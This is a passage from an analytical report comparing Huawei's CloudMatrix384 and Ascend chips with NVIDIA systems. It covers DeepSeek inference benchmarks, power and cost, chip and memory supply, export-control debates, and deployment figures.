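In August 2025 *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* reported a higher decode figure for DeepSeek's model, 2,400 tokens per second per chip at a TPOT of 50 milliseconds. The xDeepServe team ran it in INT8 on 144 chips, with 60 requests per die, 2,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. A step took about 93 milliseconds, plus 2 for scheduling, and 90% of the guessed tokens were right:

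TPOT = (93 + 2) ÷ 1.9 = 50 milliseconds

throughput per chip = 2 × 60 ÷ 0.050 = 2,400 tokens per second

The acceptance rate was measured in this run, so the result is better evidence than the one that assumed 70%. The conditions were still favourable, because every request finished prefill before decode began, and decoding always used the most probable next token, which makes the output easier to predict.

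The higher figure doesn't show that the system got faster after June. At 70% acceptance, the same steps would have given about 2,150 tokens per second at 56 milliseconds. Zuo and colleagues had already reported 2,360 for 2,048-token prompts, also assuming 70% acceptance, though with shorter answers, which kept the cache smaller. Tan's result of 1,745 tokens per second at 55 milliseconds is in roughly the same range. Huawei's decode figures thus agree fairly well, allowing for context length and acceptance rate.

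The xDeepServe team also tried dividing the work differently across all 384 chips, with 480 dies computing attention and 288 running experts. This setup served 46,080 requests at once. It let one decode instance use the whole machine and produce about 920,000 tokens per second in total, but throughput per chip was still 2,400 tokens per second.

In a workload representative of Huawei's production service, prompts averaged 13,000 tokens and ran up to 64,000, while answers averaged 2,100. On 16 servers, half for prefill and half for decode, the first token arrived after 900 milliseconds and TPOT averaged 34.8 milliseconds. These results show that the machine can respond quickly to long and varied prompts, but the number of chips each user needs can't be calculated from them because the team gives no throughput for this workload.

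### Against NVIDIA's newer machines

By the time Huawei's paper appeared, the H100 was no longer NVIDIA's best chip. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), published the same month, reported that the GB200 NVL72, which uses NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, decoded 7,583 tokens per second per GPU for 2,000-token inputs.

In a second part that September, LMSYS raised the figure to 13,386 tokens per second per GPU, with prefill at 26,156. It stored attention data in FP8 and ran the experts in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, which halves the memory traffic for their weights. At 1,408 requests per GPU, that rate implies a TPOT of about 105 milliseconds. LMSYS found that cutting the batch to 768 reduced throughput by only about a tenth, which would put the GB200 at about 12,000 tokens per second with a TPOT of about 64 milliseconds, without MTP.

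Part of this lead comes from the number format. With 16-bit attention and FP8 experts, the GB200 reached 9,087 tokens per second in decode and 18,471 in prefill. This prefill rate is still more than three times Huawei's default figure. The GB200's prompts were half as long, but that probably explains little of the gap, since SGLang's prefill rate on the H100 fell by only 8% when prompts grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens.

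SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs a public benchmark called InferenceX that measures whole systems with both phases active. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives results from 22 May 2026 for R1's updated version, in 4-bit precision with MTP and about 1,000 tokens each of input and output. The GB200 processed 14,659 tokens per second per GPU at 56 milliseconds, and 12,660 at 23 milliseconds. These totals count input as well as output and divide by all GPUs, including those doing prefill. Taking half the tokens as output and dividing by the decode GPUs alone gives figures that can stand beside Huawei's:

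| System | Number format | Prompt length (tokens) | TPOT (ms) | Output tokens/s per decode chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384, June 2025 | INT8 | 1,024 | 46.8 | 2,733 |
| CloudMatrix384, August 2025 | INT8 | 2,000 | 50 | 2,400 |
| GB200, September 2025 | FP8 and 4-bit | 2,000 | about 105 | 13,386 |
| GB200, May 2026 | 4-bit | 1,024 | 56 | about 11,700 |
| GB200, May 2026 | 4-bit | 1,024 | 23 | about 9,500 |

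With prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens, the GB200 delivered roughly four times the Ascend's throughput per chip at a similar wait, and more than three times at half the wait. NVIDIA's results benefited from eleven more months of software work and the smaller number format. Software affects throughput a good deal. LMSYS (2026) reported up to eight times as many tokens per GB200 GPU as in its InferenceX submission less than four months earlier, partly because it had moved to NVFP4.

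Other tests of Blackwell gave roughly similar results. In the MLPerf Endpoints industry benchmark, CoreWeave, a cloud provider, reported 6,496 output tokens per second per GPU for R1 on 68 GPUs of a GB200 NVL72. This is more than five times the output of about 1,200 per NPU that Huawei's two pools could produce, though the workloads differed. For the newer GB300, vLLM (2026), another open-source serving project, reported prefill at 22,476 tokens per second per GPU, with R1 in 4-bit precision and 2,000-token inputs.

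Throughput falls sharply with long contexts, even on NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports a maximum of 226 tokens per second per GPU for R1 in NVFP4, with inputs of 128,000 tokens and outputs of 8,000. Record throughput on short prompts is therefore a poor guide to the cost of serving long documents on either Huawei's or NVIDIA's hardware.

The gap between chip generations also widens when each user receives tokens faster. In FP8, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, SemiAnalysis measured 8,703 tokens per second per GB300 GPU and 739 per H100 when each user received 45 tokens per second, a TPOT of about 22 milliseconds. At 97 tokens per second per user, the figures were 5,528 and 154. Huawei's near-parity with the H100 at a TPOT of about 50 milliseconds is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare at lower TPOTs.

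SemiAnalysis's May 2026 results are also relevant to Huawei's decision to rely on a fast network. They compare the GB200 with the B200, another Blackwell GPU. In the GB200 NVL72, all 72 GPUs share links of 900 gigabytes per second. B200 servers join only eight GPUs that way and connect to other servers at 50 gigabytes per second per GPU. At 25 tokens per second per user, close to the speed in Huawei's headline test, the GB200's throughput was only 15% higher. At 125 tokens per second per user, it was more than four times as high, because the B200's slower network could no longer move the experts' data while the GPUs were computing.

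This supports Huawei's view that a large, fast network helps with mixture-of-experts models. But most of the benefit on NVIDIA's chips came above 75 tokens per second per user, and the fastest setting Zuo and colleagues reported was about 67.

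## Analysts' comparisons and the record of deployment

A closer counterpart to CloudMatrix384 than the H100 or H800 is NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which Zuo and colleagues left out of their comparison. SemiAnalysis had already compared the two machines in April 2025, two months before the paper, using specifications rather than tests. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, concluded that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but "arguably a generation ahead" in joining them together. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduced their original figures, and dividing the power totals by the number of accelerators gives the last row:

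| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Bandwidth of the internal network (TB/s) | 134 | 65 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Power per PFLOPS (kW) | 1.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| Power per accelerator (kW) | 1.46 | 2.01 | 0.7 |

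Counting each chip's share of the CPUs and network, an Ascend 910C draws about 28% less power than a Blackwell GPU. Huawei's machine uses so much power in total because it needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, each with less than a third of a Blackwell's 16-bit arithmetic throughput.

SemiAnalysis has since revised its power estimates. It now estimates that the CloudMatrix384 uses 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72, or 2.5 times as much per unit of computing performance, though most later accounts repeat the original figures of 3.9 and 2.3. If SemiAnalysis still estimates 145 kilowatts for the NVL72, the revision implies about 595 kilowatts for the CloudMatrix384, or 1.55 kilowatts per accelerator.

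### From peak rates to tokens

The table compares 16-bit arithmetic, but operators mostly serve R1 in 8-bit or 4-bit formats. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak rate, so Huawei keeps its lead in 8-bit formats, with about 600 PFLOPS against the NVL72's 360. The NVL72's Blackwell chips can also use a 4-bit format, in which the system reaches about 720 PFLOPS, more than Huawei's 384 chips reach in INT8.

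A peak rate is also only an upper limit. In the R1 benchmarks with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and waits of roughly 50 milliseconds per token, an Ascend produced 2,733 output tokens per second and a GB200 GPU about 11,700. If every chip in each machine did decode at those rates, the totals would be:

CloudMatrix384: 384 × 2,733 ≈ 1.05 million tokens per second

GB200 NVL72: 72 × 11,700 ≈ 0.84 million tokens per second

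Huawei's CloudMatrix384 would then lead by about 25%, compared with the 67% implied by the 16-bit figures. At SemiAnalysis's original power estimates, it would use about 0.53 joules per token, three times the NVL72's 0.17. NVIDIA's 4-bit format and later software account for part of that gap.

Price is harder to establish. The Register's *Stacking up Huawei's rack-scale boogeyman against Nvidia's best* put Huawei ahead of the GB200 only "if you ignore power and the price tag". Power probably matters less than price to a Chinese buyer. Tom's Hardware gives an electricity price of $56 per megawatt-hour for some regions of China in 2025. At that price, running the machine at 559 kilowatts for a year would cost about $274,000. The research group Epoch AI assumes that one of the 910C's successors costs about $20,000. If a 910C cost about the same, the machine's 384 chips alone would cost about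 $7.7 million.

Peak rates don't measure reliability either. Huawei's machine needs 6,912 optical transceivers, 18 per accelerator, to convert electrical signals to light and back. NVIDIA keeps the NVL72 within one rack so that it can use copper cables. In 2022 it announced a 256-GPU machine with optical links, but never put it into production because, according to Patel and colleagues, the design was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. They count software that prevents network failures among China's strengths, which may help explain why Huawei was willing to build a large machine with optical links.

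### Spending power to make up for weak chips

Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei's design suits China's resources. Since 2011 the country has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. An operator with plenty of electricity but no access to the best chips can sensibly accept a machine that uses power inefficiently. It can also spread the machine across more racks. Huawei's sixteen racks average about 35 kilowatts each, whereas NVIDIA has to supply and cool 145 kilowatts in one rack.

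A large, fast network also lets chips handle work together that they couldn't handle in small groups. For this reason, Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that analysts should judge Huawei's whole system rather than treat its approach as crude chip stacking. The GB200's lead over the B200 at high speeds per user supports this argument.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* quotes Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, in June 2025 saying that NVIDIA's technology was a generation ahead, but that "AI is a parallel problem", so a company with weaker computers can "just add more computers". A month earlier, according to TechInsights' *Huawei's CloudMatrix AI Supercomputer* (2025), he had called Huawei's technology "probably comparable to an H200". That comparison was generous to Huawei, because the H200 is an H100 with more and faster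 memory, and the 910C ran R1 about 10% slower than the H100 did. Huang also had a commercial reason to praise Huawei, since a strong Huawei weakens the case for keeping NVIDIA out of China.

His point about parallel work holds well for serving a model, since users' requests are independent. If Huawei can make enough machines, an operator who needs twice the output can install a second one.

### The supply of chips and memory

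CloudMatrix384 has more than twice as much memory per unit of 16-bit arithmetic as the NVL72, but it also needs far more silicon. According to Epoch AI, each 910C has two compute dies of about 665 square millimetres, so the whole machine uses roughly half a square metre. The NVL72's 144 dies are no more than about 850 square millimetres each, for a total of at most an eighth of a square metre.

For the 910C, much of this came from abroad. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produced most of the dies, and that Huawei got round US sanctions by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. They put the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the older 910B and 1.05 million 910Cs. In 16-bit arithmetic, 1.05 million 910Cs equal about 330,000 Blackwell GPUs. (Lockwood, who keeps a technical reference page on the chip, lists China's SMIC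 as the manufacturer, but Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies.)

The 910C uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Before the US restricted HBM exports, Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. The restriction covered loose stacks but not finished chips containing them. According to Patel and colleagues, suppliers therefore packaged HBM with a cheap processor, using solder weak enough for Chinese companies to remove the memory easily.

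Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap makes the fullest case that supply is the deciding factor. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and NVIDIA will make 5.9 million GPUs. These are equivalent to 880,000 and 23 million H100s in peak arithmetic performance, which puts Huawei's output at under 4% of NVIDIA's, or 6% at the upper end of the study's uncertainty range.

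The study projects that the stockpile of foreign HBM will run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, would raise Huawei's 2028 output to about 11% of NVIDIA's. By then the main constraint would be shifting from memory to the chips themselves. Epoch AI projects that NVIDIA's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold.

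These projections depend on uncertain inputs, especially for smuggling, and Epoch AI acknowledges that peak arithmetic is a rough proxy for performance. Converting output by memory bandwidth, which suits decode better, raises Huawei's 2028 share with Chinese HBM alone only from about 1% to 3.2%. Even if Huawei's true share were several times the projected one, it would still be far behind. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* estimates less than 1% for the current year, but it counts only the 750,000 newest chips and compares them with all of Huawei's US competitors.

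Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree that Huawei is most competitive in large systems, and SemiAnalysis acknowledges that silicon, not power, is China's constraint. They disagree less about the CloudMatrix384 itself than about how much it can help Huawei compete. The argument that supply limits Huawei is stronger, because adding computers uses more of the parts it lacks. One CloudMatrix384 can serve R1 well, but better connections between chips can't make up for China's 25-fold shortfall in output.

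### "Better than NVIDIA H100"

Press and analyst accounts of the June paper often left out the division of throughput by peak computing power. Tom's Hardware gave the figures in tokens per second per TFLOPS but also wrote that Huawei's cluster outpaced systems using the H800 and H100, which the paper shows mainly for the adjusted figures. According to a Huawei scientist cited in the same article, the company published the paper "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem".

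Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* listed 6,688 tokens per second for prefill and 1,943 for decode, and called them "better than NVIDIA H100 on similar loads". On similar loads, both figures are about 10% lower than the H100's. Forrester may have compared Huawei's idealised prefill figure with the H100's ordinary one, which is lower. Forrester also put the 910C's performance "about 33% lower" than Blackwell's, whereas Patel and colleagues had put it at one-third of Blackwell's, which is 67% lower. Forrester's warnings about power, immature software and the work of moving code from NVIDIA's platform were sounder.

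TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* compared Huawei's system with the GB200 and described it in the headline as "apparently faster than the market leader", based on peak figures alone. The sources of some figures also became unclear as they were repeated. IEEE ComSoc quotes Huawei citing "early reports" for the 300 PFLOPS and for the comparison with NVIDIA's machine. SiliconANGLE's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 server as an alternative to Nvidia's AI infrastructure* (2025) then attributed the 559 kilowatts to Huawei, although the figure was SemiAnalysis's estimate. A reader who found the same numbers in several places could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

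### The dispute over chip exports

Both sides of the American debate over selling NVIDIA chips to China could cite Huawei's progress. The US blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. SiliconANGLE reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended the reversal as a way to stop Huawei from cornering the Chinese market and putting the revenue into research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead attributed it to a trade deal over rare earth minerals. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued more broadly for sales, on the grounds that a shortage of American chips pushes China to develop its own.

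Patel and colleagues, by contrast, argued that CloudMatrix384 revealed gaps in US export controls, since Huawei had built it with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. They urged Washington to restrict HBM, chipmaking tools and servicing more effectively.

The argument resumed in December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200. McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, replied in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei could not catch NVIDIA and that the controls should stay. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he had already disputed Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* also rejects the claim that controls have failed because Chinese chips are already as good as American ones.

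The R1 results give that claim some support, but only against the H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022. They also don't show how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, imported H200s would add to China's computing capacity as well as take sales from Huawei, however efficient CloudMatrix-Infer is.

### How many machines Huawei has deployed

Huawei first installed the CloudMatrix384 in its own data centres in Wuhu, in eastern China. TweakTown's *Huawei begins deliveries of CloudMatrix 384 AI clusters in China* reported that ten companies were using it after the first deliveries in 2025. By July 2026 the number of machines had passed 750, across more than 20 industries, according to TMTPost's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026).

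TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported in September that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with the 910C. Dong and Bai (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gave the same number for the whole Ascend series. Ascend 950 supernodes were in commercial use by then, so if the Xinhua report is right, the number with the 910C could be lower.

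A thousand full CloudMatrix384 machines would contain 384,000 Ascend 910C chips. That number is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had enough memory for about 610,000 of the chips by the end of 2025 and for another 430,000 in 2026. The thousand machines would have about as much 16-bit computing power as 300,000 H100s, or roughly five days of NVIDIA's estimated output for 2026.

Sales on this scale show that Huawei can build the machine in quantity and that customers find it useful. They are poor evidence of how it performs against NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, because Chinese buyers could not legally buy that system. Lockwood also cites Huawei's decision to limit its expansion abroad because demand at home was high, but with so few alternatives available there, even a greatly inferior machine could sell out.

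### The Ascend 950 and 960

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI lists it at 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8, while the 910C reaches about 1,500 in INT8. Huawei shrank the two dies from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because it now relies more on SMIC and smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. The 950 does, however, handle FP8 and 4-bit numbers directly. The decode version, the 950DT, reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, a quarter faster than the 910C. The prefill version, the 950PR, reads at only 1.6, probably because it doesn't use HBM, which is scarce.

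Huawei again wants to compensate with size, but its supernodes have so far been smaller than planned. It announced up to 8,192 chips for the 950 generation and 15,488 for the 960. The 950 machine it showed in July 2026 had 1,024. Dong and Bai give that as the generation's maximum and put the 960 supernode at up to 4,096. Growing beyond 384 chips also risks congestion, because at 8,192, according to Epoch AI, distant chips would have to share links.

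The 960 supernode also addresses the weakness of optical links. Its converters sit within a few centimetres of the chips. Huawei told TechNode that 5,500 of them replace 40,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, roughly the estimated power draw of a CloudMatrix384. Huawei plans to release the first version of the chip, the 960DT, in early 2027.

DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is more informative than sales figures, because DeepSeek knows NVIDIA's hardware well. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that Huawei chips have run part of DeepSeek's official service for its V4 model since the day of release. By December 2026, DeepSeek said that the Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for the later V4.1 Flash. Only Huawei's and NVIDIA's software properly supported V4 on its first day, whereas only NVIDIA's had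 done so for R1. This shows that Huawei's software has matured, at least for serving. However, Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to NVIDIA.

Shan and colleagues also praise Huawei for now publishing the time per decode step and letting users multiply by their own rate of accepted guesses, instead of assuming the fixed 70% acceptance rate behind the paper's decode figure.

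MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, claimed in December 2026 that its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, matching rival models on NVIDIA's GB300 (Downing, *Huawei's Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4*, 2026). Eastmoney's *逼近3万亿、榨干两颗国芯* (2026) reports MiniMax's estimate, based on public data, that M4's throughput is two to three times that of other Chinese models on more advanced chips.

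Both claims compare different models as well as different chips. MiniMax designed M4 to need less HBM. The model moves much of its attention cache to solid-state drives and keeps only frequently used data in the chip's memory, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). M4 might gain just as much on a GB300. Comparing the chips requires running the same model on both under the same conditions. In June 2026 Shan and colleagues said they had results for V4 on Huawei's chips and planned to publish such a test against the H200 and B200.
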